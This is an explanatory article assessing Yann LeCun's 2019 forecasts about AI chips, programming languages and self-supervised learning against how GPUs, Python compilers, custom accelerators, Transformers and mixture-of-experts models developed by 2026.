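# Yann LeCun's 2019 forecasts of new AI hardware, programming languages and self-supervised learning

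## What did LeCun forecast in February 2019?

On 18 February 2019 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, opened the International Solid-State Circuits Conference (ISSCC) in San Francisco with a talk on chips for deep learning, the branch of AI that uses many-layered neural networks. *Deep Learning Hardware* (2019), the paper behind the talk, covers the history of neural-network hardware since the 1950s and LeCun's expectations for future chips, software and learning methods. Several news outlets also interviewed LeCun around that day, and some of his best-known forecasts come from these interviews, not the paper.

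LeCun joined AT&T's Bell Laboratories in 1988, New York University in 2003 and Facebook in December 2013 (Meta AI, *Yann LeCun*). Five weeks after the talk, he, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on neural networks (Facebook AI, *Turing Award presented to Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton, and Yoshua Bengio*, 2019). By 2026 he had left Facebook's parent company, Meta, and *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) lists him as executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs.

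LeCun was speaking to chip makers. CDRinfo's *ISSCC 2019 is Focusing on Memory, AI and 5G* (2018) listed IBM, Samsung, Intel and Toshiba among the presenters, and ISSCC lists the year's other plenary talks as covering 5G radio, AI chips and photonics. These companies were already looking beyond general-purpose processors, and MacSurfer's *ISSCC 2019 Preview* credited recent gains more to specialised accelerators than to those processors. LeCun was in effect telling suppliers what Facebook, a very large customer, would want. Its neural networks made about 300 trillion predictions a day, according to the paper, and each of the two to three billion photos that users uploaded daily went through a handful of networks within two seconds.

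### Training, inference and batches

A neural network is a chain of simple arithmetic steps governed by adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a program runs examples through the network, measures the error in the output and adjusts every weight slightly to shrink the error. Backpropagation calculates these adjustments by applying the chain rule of calculus backwards through the network. Inference is running the trained network on new inputs. According to Communications of the ACM, training requires more computation, while inference needs more memory access and a fast response.

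The source of the error signal depends on the kind of training. In supervised learning, a person has labelled each example ("plane", "car") and the network must reproduce the label. In reinforcement learning, the system acts and occasionally receives a single number, the reward. In self-supervised learning, the network predicts one part of its input from the rest, so no one has to label the data. Given a video clip of six frames, for example, it might predict the last two from the first four. In slides from October of that year, LeCun (2019) described the feedback as weak in reinforcement learning, medium in supervised learning and "a lot" in self-supervised learning. In brief, the case for self-supervised learning is that it gives the network more feedback.

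LeCun's best-known contribution is the convolutional network, built at Bell Labs to read handwritten zip codes. It slides small learned filters, typically three or five pixels square, across an image. Each filter responds to one pattern wherever it appears. A pooling step then summarises neighbouring responses so that small shifts in position matter less, and further layers of filters process the result.

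In 2019, as now, most of this computation ran on graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many multiplications in parallel. To keep a GPU busy, programmers feed it examples in batches. For a single example, a layer with *m* × *n* weights requires the chip to fetch *mn* weights from memory and do *mn* multiplications. For a batch of *B* examples, the chip can fetch the same weights once and do *Bmn* multiplications, and the work becomes a product of two matrices, the operation GPUs do best. With a single image, LeCun told VentureBeat, "you're going to waste resources". Convolutions partly avoid this problem because a filter reuses the same few weights at every position in the image, and much of LeCun's advice to chip designers depends on this reuse.

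### The lesson of Bell Labs

In the paper, LeCun uses history to argue that researchers pursue the ideas their tools can run. "The tools at our disposal fashion our thoughts more than we care to admit," he wrote. From the 1950s to the 1980s, neural networks used neurons with only two possible outputs, largely because multiplication took a lot of computing power and these neurons need only addition. Backpropagation needs neurons whose output varies smoothly. Those became practical when workstations approached a million multiply-and-add operations a second, which LeCun gives as one reason backpropagation, despite its simplicity, caught on only in the late 1980s.

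LeCun attributed the revival of neural networks around 2013 partly to open-source libraries, along with better methods, larger datasets and cheap programmable GPUs. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, working in Hinton's laboratory, won a major image-recognition contest with a convolutional network on GPUs, cutting the error rate from 25 to 16 per cent. Krizhevsky's team released its code, and within two years almost everyone in computer vision was using convolutional networks.

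LeCun had also seen good chips that nobody adopted. From the mid-1980s, the Bell Labs group spent a decade on neural-network chips. An early one was a fixed array of resistors that multiplied a vector by a matrix in analog form, by summing electric currents. The group soon found that a chip it could not reprogram was of little use. By 1991 it had ANNA, which computed in analog form but had digital inputs and outputs. ANNA had 64 neurons with 64 weights each, stored as charge on capacitors. It ran a convolutional network with 130,000 connections in about a millisecond, roughly 500 times faster than the best workstations of the time.

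Säckinger, Boser and colleagues (1992), in *Application of the ANNA neural network chip to high-speed character recognition*, reported that the chip was also accurate, reading 1,000 characters a second with about the same error rate as a full-precision simulation, 5 per cent. In *A Neurocomputer Board Based on the ANNA Neural Network Chip*, Säckinger, Boser and Jackel found that a circuit board combining ANNA with an ordinary signal processor recognised characters 10 to 100 times faster than the signal processor alone. The rate at which the board could supply data and instructions, rather than the chip, limited the speed. Even after retraining, the system had to reject slightly more digits as too doubtful to get errors down to 1 per cent, setting aside 11.5 per cent compared with 9.1 per cent at full precision.

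ANNA was nearly used commercially to read envelopes and cheques, but software on ordinary signal processors replaced it. The networks themselves did well, and by the late 1990s the team's system was reading between 10 and 20 per cent of all cheques in the United States. LeCun added that FPGAs, chips whose circuits a user can rewire, matched ANNA's speed within two years. The work the paper cites for this, Cloutier, Cosatto and colleagues (1996), in *VIP*, dates from about four years after the first ANNA papers, so "two years" may be too short. That doesn't change the conclusion that exotic technology is hard to bring to market and that the speed of the whole system matters more than the speed of the chip.

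LeCun concluded in the paper that specialised hardware "does not enable new methods", and he attributed the success of GPUs to their generality and their software. This complicates the case for custom AI chips, so he recommended different hardware for different uses. He argued that research needs flexible, programmable machines with high numerical precision, because a researcher whose experiment fails must be able to rule out rounding errors. Routine retraining of a proven model can run on specialised chips with lower precision. Inference in data centres suits a dedicated accelerator, and phones and headsets need one that draws very little power.

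### The trends in the paper

LeCun's answer to whether deep learning needs its own hardware was "a resounding yes". The closing section lists seven trends that chip designers should prepare for.

1. **More self-supervised learning, and larger networks.** Raw video offers almost unlimited training data once nobody has to label it, and bigger networks can absorb more of it.
2. **Dynamic networks.** The structure of the network changes with each input, much as a program with loops and conditions takes a different path through its code each time.
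3. **Hardware efficient at batch size one.** Inputs that take different paths do not line up into one matrix product. LeCun inferred that chips would stop relying on matrix products as their basic operation.
4. **Unusual number formats.** Neural networks tolerate imprecise arithmetic. An 8-bit logarithmic format had cut power use in inference on a standard image network with a negligible loss of accuracy.
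5. **Sparse activation.** Only a small part of a very large network works on any one input. LeCun compared this with the brain, where neurons average 2 per cent of their maximum activity, and imagined chips in which idle units consume nothing.
6. **Fast nearest-neighbour lookup.** A network with a separate memory finds a stored fact by comparing a query with the stored keys, and a very large memory would need hardware for that search.
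7. **Networks on graphs.** Molecules and social networks are sets of points and links, which fit badly into the regular tables of numbers that current chips expect.

LeCun qualified the list by saying that most of the computation would probably still be convolutions. This contradicts the list less than it seems to, because for inference he wanted chips that exploit the regular pattern of a convolution directly, without first turning it into a matrix product. But it ties his hardware advice to convolutional networks. He briefly mentioned the Transformer, the attention-based design that underlies today's large language models, as "increasingly popular" in translation and language understanding.

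LeCun was skeptical of two fashionable ideas, analog and spiking chips, and his doubts carry some weight because he had worked on analog chips. Analog chips would need a fixed physical memory cell for every weight, which limits how much designers can reuse circuits, and he read the evidence on power as favouring digital designs. Spiking chips, whose neurons communicate in pulses like biological ones, performed considerably worse on realistic convolutional networks, and no learning method for them came close to the accuracy of backpropagation.

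### How firm each claim was

LeCun's wording ranges from plain assertion to speculation, and a fair check of the forecasts has to keep the difference.

| Forecast in the paper | LeCun's wording | Firmness |
|---|---|---|
| Most systems will learn by self-supervision | "will largely be trained" | Flat |
| Networks will grow | "much larger than they are today" | Flat |
| Demand for deep-learning hardware will rise | "will undoubtedly increase" | Flat |
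| Memory modules will spread and grow | "will become commonplace and very large" | Flat |
| Hardware must work at batch size one | "we will need" | Flat about the need, silent on who will meet it |
| Activations will become sparse | "it is likely" | Probable |
| Convolutions will remain the bulk of computation | "chances are" | Probable |
| Graph networks will spread | "We foresee an increase" | Probable, with no size given |
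| Unusual number formats will make inference cheaper | "a distinct possibility" | Possible |
| Machines will gain common sense | "one may hypothesize" | Conditional hypothesis |
| A new language will replace Python | "A second option" | An option, with doubts about adoption |

LeCun's claim about self-supervised learning was bolder than it may now sound, because he wrote in the same paper that almost all practical applications of deep learning used supervised learning. He was more cautious about common sense, writing only that some form of it "could emerge" if machines came to learn how the world works by watching it. He was less careful in the next paragraph, where he wrote that future systems would "eventually" acquire it. He used the words "I predict" for a narrower claim, that self-supervised models able to forecast the results of actions will be the centrepiece of systems for robotic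 grasping and autonomous driving.

The paper says Python is slow and uses a lot of memory, but people love it for its libraries. It describes two remedies. One is a compiler that turns a large part of Python into fast, standalone programs, as PyTorch, Facebook's deep-learning software, had begun to do. The other is a new compiled language, perhaps resembling Julia or Skip, though LeCun warned that users' attachment to Python's libraries would limit the new language's adoption.

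LeCun gave no probabilities for these forecasts and almost no dates. "The short and medium term", for convolutions in inference, is about as close as the paper comes to a date. The claims that can be checked are mostly about proportions. By writing "largely" and "the bulk", LeCun committed himself to more than half.

### What the interviews added

The best-known article on the talk, *Facebook's chief AI scientist: Deep learning may need a new programming language*, was published by VentureBeat, which had interviewed LeCun by phone. Its opening line describes a language "more flexible and easier to work with than Python". The headline presents the new language as a forecast, but LeCun's quoted words are narrower and leave the question open. He said that Google, Facebook and others had projects to design a compiled language efficient enough for deep learning, but that "it's not clear at all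 that the community will follow".

Waters (2019) reported in the Financial Times article *Facebook joins Amazon and Google in AI chip race* that Facebook was developing custom chips alongside a project with Intel, and that LeCun considered even Google's TPU, a custom AI chip, "still fairly generic". LeCun had already said in May 2018 that Facebook was working on chips to filter live video, according to Fortune (2018). Waters also reported the hope of a digital assistant with enough common sense to talk about any subject, which LeCun said "won't happen tomorrow".

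LeCun was most direct about GPUs in a Bloomberg interview, which appeared in The Irish Times as *Facebook working on a new class of semiconductor, AI researcher suggests*. He said they would stay important for research for the moment but were ill-suited to running trained models, whether in data centres or on phones. The paper's division of uses also suggests this.

The forecast that most resembles later practice appeared in Fortune. In *Facebook's Chief A.I. Scientist Yann LeCun On the Future of Computer Chips*, Vanian (2019) reported that new kinds of network would first learn general knowledge from a wide mix of data, and developers would then refine them for harder tasks. This is Vanian's paraphrase, and the paper does not describe the two-stage method.

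LeCun was more emphatic in the talk than in print, telling the audience that "the next AI revolution will not be supervised or purely reinforced," according to Synced's *Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0* (2019). LeCun conceded, however, that self-supervised learning did not yet work very well on video. A slide likened intelligence to a cake, with self-supervised learning as the sponge, supervised learning as the icing and reinforcement learning as the cherry. Researchers at Google's DeepMind had answered an earlier version with a picture of a cake covered in cherries. Pieter Abbeel of Berkeley supported the point behind their joke with a method that draws a reward signal even from failed attempts, by treating whatever happened as if it had been the goal. This addresses LeCun's complaint about scarce rewards, at least for tasks where a program can relabel the goal.

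At the conference, LeCun gave a timeframe for one forecast in an interview for ZDNet's article *AI is changing the entire nature of compute*. He said that in "five, ten years" computers would mostly be doing "things like deep learning", as measured by operations or energy, not sales. The forecast can therefore be checked between 2024 and 2029.

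## Did new chips and a new language replace GPUs and Python?

In 2026 AI researchers still write Python, and Nvidia's GPUs still supply most of the world's AI computing power. But compilers now turn much of that Python into fast GPU code, which is close to one of the two remedies LeCun described. Google and Amazon have also each deployed millions of custom chips.

### Why Python is slow, and when that matters

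Python normally runs through an interpreter, a program that carries out instructions one at a time. A Python variable can hold any type of value, so the interpreter has to check the value's type at every step. Adding two numbers this way takes tens of nanoseconds, compared with less than one in compiled code. A small whole number takes 28 bytes of memory in Python and four or eight in a compiled language.

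AI programs mostly avoid this slowdown because Python does so little of the arithmetic. One line of Python can call a library that multiplies two tables with millions of entries in C++ or GPU code. A contributor to the Julia forum thread *Has Julia met your need for AI and ML?* gave the example of DeepSpeed, Microsoft's library for training very large models. Python makes up 69 per cent of its source code but, by the contributor's estimate, about 0 per cent of its running time.

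Python becomes a problem when a program must run without it, on a phone for instance, or when the program takes so many small steps that the interpreter can't keep the chip busy. This is easy to fix if a network performs the same operations on every input. A tool runs the network once, records the operations in order and saves the list with the weights. LeCun pointed to ONNX, a standard file format for such lists, which many programs can run without Python.

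Such a recording doesn't work for dynamic networks, whose structure depends on the input. For example, a network might process a sentence repeatedly until its confidence in the meaning is high enough. A recording made on one sentence might contain five passes when the next sentence needs nine. It includes the steps from that one run but omits the Python loop that determines when to stop. An export tool therefore has to translate the program's decisions as well as its arithmetic.

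LeCun's two remedies, a compiler for Python and a new compiled language, were both ways of doing that. He said the compiler might need a small auxiliary language for low-level numerical work, and the new language should be interactive, run code in parallel safely and infer most types automatically.

### What became of the new languages

Skip, which LeCun named beside Julia as a possible model, was an odd choice because it wasn't designed for numerical computing. Facebook had also already ended the project in 2018, after three years, according to its *A programming language to skip the things you have already computed* (2018). Skip did offer safe parallelism, because its compiler tracks which functions can change shared data. But its designers mainly wanted caching, so that a program could reuse old results and recompute only what had changed. A Facebook engineer quoted in Synced's *Facebook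 Open-Sources SKIP Programming Language* (2018) said the goal was to bring this caching to the company's code in Hack, its in-house web language.

Google made a more serious attempt with Swift for TensorFlow, which extended Swift, Apple's compiled language, so that the compiler could compute the derivatives that backpropagation needs. It was probably among the Google projects LeCun had in mind when he spoke to VentureBeat. Programmers could call Python libraries from Swift, which should have eased his main worry about adoption, but Google archived the project in February 2021. According to TensorFlow, the work on derivatives continues in the official Swift compiler, and the bridge to Python continues as a separate project. In *Welp! Swift for TensorFlow Archived*, Julia users recalled that Google had picked Swift over Julia partly because Swift had a much larger community. Most of that community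 wrote iPhone apps, so its size may not have helped much.

Julia is still being developed but remains little used in AI. Its developers had reached version 1.12.4 by February 2026, with 1.13 in testing, according to JuliaLang's *This month in Julia world* (2026). Berman and Ginesin (2024), in *The State of Julia for Scientific Machine Learning*, assessed it as a replacement for Python and concluded that problems in the language itself were holding back adoption. Claster (2025), in *User & Developer Survey 2025*, surveyed 721 Julia users and found some of the same problems. Half complained of slow compilation, and 46 per cent complained that Julia could not produce self-contained programs. LeCun had wanted a compiled language for that purpose. The most common non-technical complaint, at 63 per cent, was that too few people in their field used Julia. The respondents were enthusiasts, recruited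 largely through Julia's own channels, and 57 per cent of them also used Python regularly. Three-quarters used Julia for research, but only 15 per cent used it for a business-critical task.

Mojo comes closest to what LeCun described. Its maker, Modular, was co-founded by Chris Lattner, who created Swift and helped start Swift for TensorFlow. Mojo has Python-like syntax and compiles to fast code for ordinary processors, GPUs and other AI chips. When Mojo launched in 2023, Modular planned for it to accept all existing Python code, which would have given it immediate access to Python's libraries. Willison (2026), in *Mojo🔥 is now open source*, recounts that Modular dropped this as a firm goal around August 2025. Mojo is now a separate language aimed mainly at GPU programming, so it competes more with the C++ dialect that specialists use to write GPU code than with the Python that researchers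 use to describe networks.

Modular (2026) released Mojo 1.0 on 11 August 2026, promising that programs written in it would not keep breaking, and published the compiler's source code a week later. Qualcomm (2026), which makes chips for phones and data centres, had completed its purchase of Modular on 29 July. Techzine relayed doubts about whether other chip makers' customers would trust a language that Qualcomm controls. Publishing the compiler's code partly addresses that worry, since anyone can now copy and modify it. Nearly 200 people have contributed to Mojo's standard library, which is respectable for a young language but far fewer than have contributed to Python's. It is too early to call Mojo a failure, but it has not displaced anything more than seven years after the talk.

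### How Python got its compilers

LeCun's example of compiled Python was Torch.Jit, new in PyTorch 1.0 and later known as TorchScript. Programmers could either let it record one run of the network, which lost any decision that depended on the input, or rewrite the network in the restricted Python that TorchScript supported. When the PyTorch team announced version 2.0 in 2022, it said it had struggled to capture even half of the real programs it tried with TorchScript and similar tools. The replacement, torch.compile, captured 99 per cent of them with no changes to the code.

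A function of three lines is enough to show how it works:

```python
@torch.compile
def f(x, w, b):
    y = x * w
    z = y + b
    return torch.relu(z)
```

Here *x*, *w* and *b* are lists of *N* numbers in the GPU's memory, and `relu` replaces negative numbers with zero. Without the first line, Python would launch three separate GPU programs, known as kernels. The multiplication reads 2*N* numbers and writes *N*, the addition does the same, and `relu` reads *N* and writes *N*. In total, the kernels move 8*N* numbers to or from memory. Moving them takes nearly all the time because the arithmetic is so simple.

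With `@torch.compile`, the first call goes differently. The tool intercepts the function before the interpreter runs it and steps through it with stand-ins for *x*, *w* and *b*, which carry a size and a number type but no actual values. It records three operations (multiply, add, `relu`) and the conditions under which the recording holds, such as the number type. It then merges the three into one kernel, whose core looks roughly like this:

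```python
x = tl.load(x_ptr + i)
w = tl.load(w_ptr + i)
b = tl.load(b_ptr + i)
tl.store(out_ptr + i, tl.maximum(x * w + b, 0.0))
```

Many copies of the kernel run in parallel, each on its own block of positions *i*. The intermediate results *y* and *z* stay in the processor, which cuts memory traffic from 8*N* numbers to 4*N*, and one launch replaces three. On later calls, the tool checks its conditions and, if they hold, runs the finished kernel immediately.

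If the function contained the line `if z.sum() > 0:`, the tool couldn't determine which branch the program would take, because the stand-ins have no values. It would compile the code before the `if`, run the `if` in ordinary Python, and compile what follows separately. This fallback is slower than compiling the whole function, but it works, and it is probably the main reason torch.compile succeeded where TorchScript didn't. Across more than 180 models on an Nvidia A100 GPU, the PyTorch team measured average speed-ups of 2.27 times for inference and 1.41 times for training.

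LeCun had asked for programs that run without any Python, which is a stricter requirement. PyTorch has a separate export tool for that, but it must capture the whole network in one piece, so programmers still have to rewrite decisions like the one above.

The kernel in the example is written in Triton, a language OpenAI released in 2021. Triton uses Python's syntax, but a compiler translates it directly into GPU code. It fits LeCun's description of an "auxiliary domain-specific language" for low-level operations well, though the example he gave, Facebook's Tensor Comprehensions, did not last.

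Google's JAX, first released in 2018, works similarly but has stricter rules. It also records a function by running it on placeholder inputs, then a compiler called XLA turns the recording into code for GPUs or Google's TPUs. If the function branches on a value that is unknown during recording, JAX raises an error, and the programmer has to rewrite the branch in a special form. Google trains its Gemini models with JAX. In *State of machine learning in Julia*, a developer who maintains libraries for PyTorch, JAX and Julia wrote that working in JAX and in Julia felt "remarkably similar". If so, Python users could get much of what Julia offered without giving up their libraries, which weakened the case for switching.

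Python was already the most popular language for machine learning in 2019. As of August 2025, it was the main language of nearly half of all new AI projects on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, according to GitHub's *What the fastest-growing tools reveal about how software is being built*. GitHub counted 582,000 AI projects in Python that year, up 51 per cent, against 88,000 in JavaScript and 86,000 in TypeScript. TypeScript, a language for web applications, grew faster, at 78 per cent. Many of those projects probably just put an interface on someone else's model, so they are weak evidence of how people build models.

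AI coding tools could still draw developers away from Python. Giving up its libraries is much easier if an AI system can translate one in an afternoon. Modular is counting on this. When it dropped its goal of making Mojo accept all Python code, it cited how well AI tools already translated Python programs to Mojo, and Mojo 1.0 came with instructions that teach coding agents to port code and write GPU programs. But this is a vendor's account of its own product, and no count of projects yet shows developers leaving Python because of these tools. The tools also make it easier to stay with Python, since an agent that can write Mojo kernels can write Triton kernels and leave the surrounding Python unchanged.

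### Who supplies the computing power

The best public numbers on chips come from Epoch AI, a research group that infers sales from company accounts and analysts' reports. It estimates that Nvidia's chips provide over 60 per cent of all AI computing power, and that Google's and Amazon's make up much of the rest. Its estimates for the third quarter of 2025 are as follows.

| Designer | Computing power supplied, in H100-equivalents | Share |
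|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2.37 million | 61% |
| Google | 0.80 million | 20% |
| Amazon | 0.39 million | 10% |
| AMD | 0.20 million | 5% |
| Huawei | 0.13 million | 3% |

An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a GPU from 2022, based on specified maximum speeds for 8-bit arithmetic. The measure ignores memory and software, so it is only a rough guide to useful work, and is roughest for inference, where memory often limits speed. It also greatly affects the ranking, because by number of chips, Google and Amazon together took about 1.36 million of their own designs that quarter, more than the 1.03 million that Nvidia sold.

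On these estimates Nvidia's share was nearly the same in early 2024, at 62 per cent, while Google's rose from 13 to 20 per cent. The capacity of custom chips has grown enormously, but so has that of other chips. Epoch AI estimates that total capacity has grown by a factor of 3.3 each year.

Ownership is less one-sided. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI computing power. This is equivalent to 5 million H100s, with TPUs accounting for almost 4 million. Nvidia chips provide most of the capacity at Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle.

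LeCun's claim in The Irish Times that GPUs were ill-suited to inference was wrong as a guide to what companies would buy. Chen (2026), in *Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite growing competition*, reported in June that Nvidia was extending its dominance from training deeper into inference. LeCun's claim holds up better as a judgement about engineering. Google runs much of its own AI on TPUs, and Anthropic, one of the largest AI developers, gets its computing power mainly from Google and Amazon, the two companies with the most custom chips.

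GPUs have also changed since LeCun's judgement. Nvidia began adding dedicated units for matrix products in 2017 and has given them more of the work in each generation since, so a 2026 GPU is partly the specialised chip he was asking for. Nvidia has also adopted technology from Groq, a maker of inference chips, for the fastest responses.

### Facebook's own chips

Facebook's chip plans in 2019 were modest. CDRinfo quoted Facebook executive Jason Taylor as saying the company's own chip was "not the equivalent" of Google's TPU. Taylor expected about 50 companies to release AI accelerators, but because a new chip takes two years to deploy, he wondered whether the workloads they targeted would still matter by then. Facebook was therefore backing Glow, a compiler that would let the same neural network run on chips from many manufacturers.

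Facebook's best-known partner was Intel, and the two companies announced a joint inference chip in January 2019. Detrick (2019), in *Intel and Facebook Teaming Up to Create New A.I. Chip*, gave tagging friends in photos as a possible use. Tom's Hardware identified the chip as Intel's Nervana processor in *Facebook Is Working On Its Own Semiconductor Design*. Intel launched it that November, roughly on time. A month later Intel bought Habana, a rival chip designer, for about $2 billion, and in early 2020 it wound down the Nervana line in favour of Habana's chips.

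In March 2019, Facebook showed hardware that included two chips, Kings Canyon for inference and Mount Shasta for converting video. Its engineers were developing both with outside firms, including Intel and Qualcomm, so SiliconANGLE's *Facebook opens up its internal AI training hardware and custom-built chips* (2019) overstated Facebook's role by describing them as internally designed.

Facebook's parent company, by then renamed Meta, announced its own AI chip, the Meta Training and Inference Accelerator (MTIA), in 2023 and a faster version in 2024. Despite the name, both were for inference, mainly to rank posts and advertisements. LeCun had mentioned in his paper that many of Facebook's predictions came from simple ranking networks of this kind, but the ideal data-centre chip he described was an accelerator for convolutional networks. Meta thus built the dedicated inference chip he wanted,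 but for a different kind of network. It began testing a training chip in 2025 and has since announced further generations for generative AI. Epoch AI leaves MTIA out of its ownership figures because Meta makes far fewer chips than Google or Amazon.

### Phones and lawnmowers

LeCun also expected neural networks to move onto phones, headsets and household devices. He told Vanian about a lawnmower that could tell weeds from garden roses, and named batteries as an obstacle. Phones now routinely use small networks to recognise faces, transcribe speech and improve photos without a server, running them on parts of the processor built for the purpose. Farm sprayers can also use them to pick out weeds among crops as they drive.

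Some large language models now run on phones, but the most capable ones are far too large. Apple's phones run a model with about 3 billion weights, which would fill 6 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits each. It fits only because Apple compresses the weights heavily, and harder requests go to a data centre. LeCun expected inference to grow both on devices and in data centres, and it did.

### Is software the common cause?

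People seem to have kept Python for its libraries. Swift for TensorFlow and Julia both had technical advantages over the Python of 2019, but neither had enough users to build an equivalent set. It is less clear that people kept GPUs because Python's libraries run best on them.

Software is only part of the answer for chips, and Google's TPU is a reason to doubt that it explains everything. The TPU started with no outside software. But Google wrote the compiler and libraries, owned the data centres and had enough work of its own to keep the chips busy, so it didn't have to persuade anyone else to switch. The design was also general enough to stay useful when the popular models changed. A chip built around convolutions in 2019 would have been a poor fit for the Transformers that were widespread a few years later, which is the risk Taylor described. TPUs multiply matrices, and Transformers rely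 heavily on that operation. GPUs had the same advantage, which might have kept them ahead even with weaker software.

Programmers can also switch chips more easily than languages, because a compiler can hide the change of chip. Someone who writes JAX need hardly notice whether the program runs on a GPU or a TPU, whereas someone who moves to Julia has to learn Julia. The compilers that kept Python in use have therefore helped Nvidia's competitors, and a chip maker with too little software now has good reason to buy a compiler company, as Qualcomm did.

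## Did neural networks outgrow batches and matrix products?

No, the networks that use most AI computing power in 2026 consist almost entirely of matrix products, and companies run them in very large batches. LeCun was right that big networks would become sparse, but he expected smaller batches, and the kind of sparsity that became common needs larger ones.

LeCun expected dynamic, sparse and graph-shaped networks to end the use of batches, and therefore of matrix products, because the inputs to such networks vary in size. A molecule of 12 atoms, for example, doesn't fit into the same table as one of 40. He also saw "no algorithmic reason" to batch at all; programmers did it because it suited the hardware.

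The reasoning holds if networks change and chips have to follow. In practice, researchers mostly designed networks to suit the chips they had, as LeCun's own history of the field would suggest.

### How a Transformer works

A Transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a model with 5,120 numbers in each list and 40 layers. Each layer has an attention stage, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward stage, which processes each token separately.

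In the attention stage, the program multiplies each token's list by three tables of weights to get three new lists, called the query, the key and the value. It compares the token's query with its own key and the key of every earlier token, multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results to get a score. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1. For two tokens with scores of 2 and 0, the shares are 0.88 and 0.12, so the output is 0.88 times the first token's value plus 0.12 times the second's. In "The nurse rang the plumber because her sink had cracked", a trained network might give a high score to the query for "her" and the key for "nurse".

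The rows of *Q*, *K* and *V* hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and *k* is the length of a key. The whole stage is softmax(*QK*ᵀ/√*k*)*V*, where dividing by √*k* prevents extreme scores. The feed-forward stage multiplies each list by a large table of weights, applies a simple function such as `relu`, and multiplies the result by a second table.

Almost all of this is matrix products. The weights are the same for every token, so a text of 1,000 tokens is already a batch of 1,000. Many older language networks had to finish one word before starting the next, so a GPU could do little of the work in parallel. Programmers can batch texts of different lengths by packing them end to end and blocking attention between them. DeepSeek wasted at most one position in 10,000 on padding this way, and it trained V4.1-Flash on batches of 100.6 million tokens, spread over many chips.

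The Transformer also undermined LeCun's forecast that convolutions would remain most of the computation. Convolutional networks are still common in cameras and other small devices, but large language models hardly use convolutions. DeepSeek removed two convolutions from V4.1-Flash's design. It replaced one in the image encoder with an ordinary matrix product, which suited its training method better, and dropped the other because the gain didn't justify the added complexity.

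LeCun's one technical defence is that a Transformer can be described as using convolutions. It applies the same weights at every position, and his paper points out that an ordinary layer can count as a convolution with a 1 × 1 filter. But a 1 × 1 convolution is a matrix product, and the regularities he wanted chips to exploit come largely from wider filters, which overlap as they slide across an image.

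### How large a batch does a GPU need?

Suppose a layer multiplies each input by a *d* × *d* matrix of 16-bit (2-byte) weights. For a batch of *B* inputs, the chip does 2*Bd*² operations, because each weight requires one multiplication and one addition per input. It reads the weights once, which is 2*d*² bytes, so it does *B* operations per byte of weights read.

Nvidia's data sheet for the H100 gives a memory speed of 3.35 trillion bytes a second and a 16-bit computing rate of 1,979 trillion operations a second. The computing rate assumes that the chip can skip half the weights because they are zero, so the ordinary rate is about 990 trillion. The H100 can therefore do about 295 operations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory. With fewer than about 295 inputs in a batch, it spends part of its time waiting for memory. *Roofline Analysis* gives the same threshold. Custom AI chips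 have the same problem, and *All About Rooflines* uses a threshold of 240 for Google's TPUs.

For example, with *d* = 8,192 the weights fill 134 megabytes, and the H100 takes 40 microseconds to read them. The arithmetic for one input takes 0.14 microseconds, so the arithmetic units are idle more than 99 per cent of the time. With 295 inputs, the arithmetic also takes 40 microseconds, so the chip can finish all of them in roughly the time it takes to finish one. Reading the inputs and writing the outputs also takes time, which raises the threshold for this layer to about 320.

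Training easily supplies batches of this size. Inference is harder because a language model works in two phases, as imec's *What is your GPU* explains. Prefill processes the whole prompt at once, so a long prompt is a large batch. Decode then produces the answer one token at a time, since each token depends on the ones before it. For a single user, decode therefore has a batch size of one, and memory speed almost always limits it.

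LeCun wrote that "batching is out of the question" for inference. That is still true on a phone, which has one user. But a popular chatbot has thousands of users at any moment, and their requests all use the same weights, so the server can produce the next token for hundreds of them together. LeCun seems to have assumed that a batch had to come from one user.

However, batching across users doesn't help with attention. To avoid recomputing keys and values, the server keeps a separate cache of them for each conversation, so the chip has to fetch twice as much data for twice as many users. In the simplest form of attention, the chip does about one operation per byte fetched at 16-bit precision, whatever the batch size.

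LeCun had identified a real problem here, and designers addressed it by changing the network. In the latent attention that DeepSeek introduced in 2024, many queries share one compressed cache, so the chip can reuse each number it fetches. *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* (2025) found that this design, with some reordering of the calculations, brings attention close to the chip's ideal ratio of computation to memory access at any batch size. The operation is again a matrix product, with the queries taking the place of the batch.

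### Sparse networks that need bigger batches

Sparse activation is the forecast on this list that LeCun most clearly got right. It is now used in mixture of experts, which replaces the feed-forward stage with many smaller networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. The model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, a Chinese model released in July 2026, lists 2.8 trillion weights, of which 104 billion are active for each token.

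*GC-MoE K3* (2026) describes how the selection works. A small table of weights, the router, turns the token's list of 7,168 numbers into 896 scores, one for each expert. The program adds a correction to each score, picks the 16 experts with the highest totals, and blends their outputs in proportion to the uncorrected scores. Two more experts process every token. The corrections prevent a few experts from getting most of the work. DeepSeek uses the same method and adjusts the corrections after every training step according to how much work each expert did. It uses separate sets of corrections for text and images.

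Kimi K3 thus uses 1.8 per cent of its selectable experts at a time. The similarity to the 2 per cent that LeCun quoted for the brain is a coincidence, because his figure measured the average activity of a neuron. He also had much finer sparsity in mind, down to single units, whereas every weight inside a chosen expert takes part in an ordinary matrix product.

Different tokens take different paths through such a model, but software can still sort them into one batch per expert and run one matrix product on each batch. This works because the experts are all the same size and each layer has only a few hundred of them.

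The drawback is that each expert processes only part of the batch. DeepSeek-V3, from 2024, uses 8 of 256 experts for each token, so an expert receives on average 1/32 of the tokens. From a batch of 295 tokens, it gets about nine, far too few to keep an H100 busy. To give every expert 295 tokens, the server needs a batch of about 9,400, and newer models need even larger batches.

| Model | Total weights | Active per token | Experts selected | Batch that gives each expert 295 tokens |
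|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 671 billion | 37 billion | 8 of 256 | 9,440 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (2026) | 552 billion | 16 billion | 6 of 384 | 18,880 |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 16 of 896 | 16,520 |

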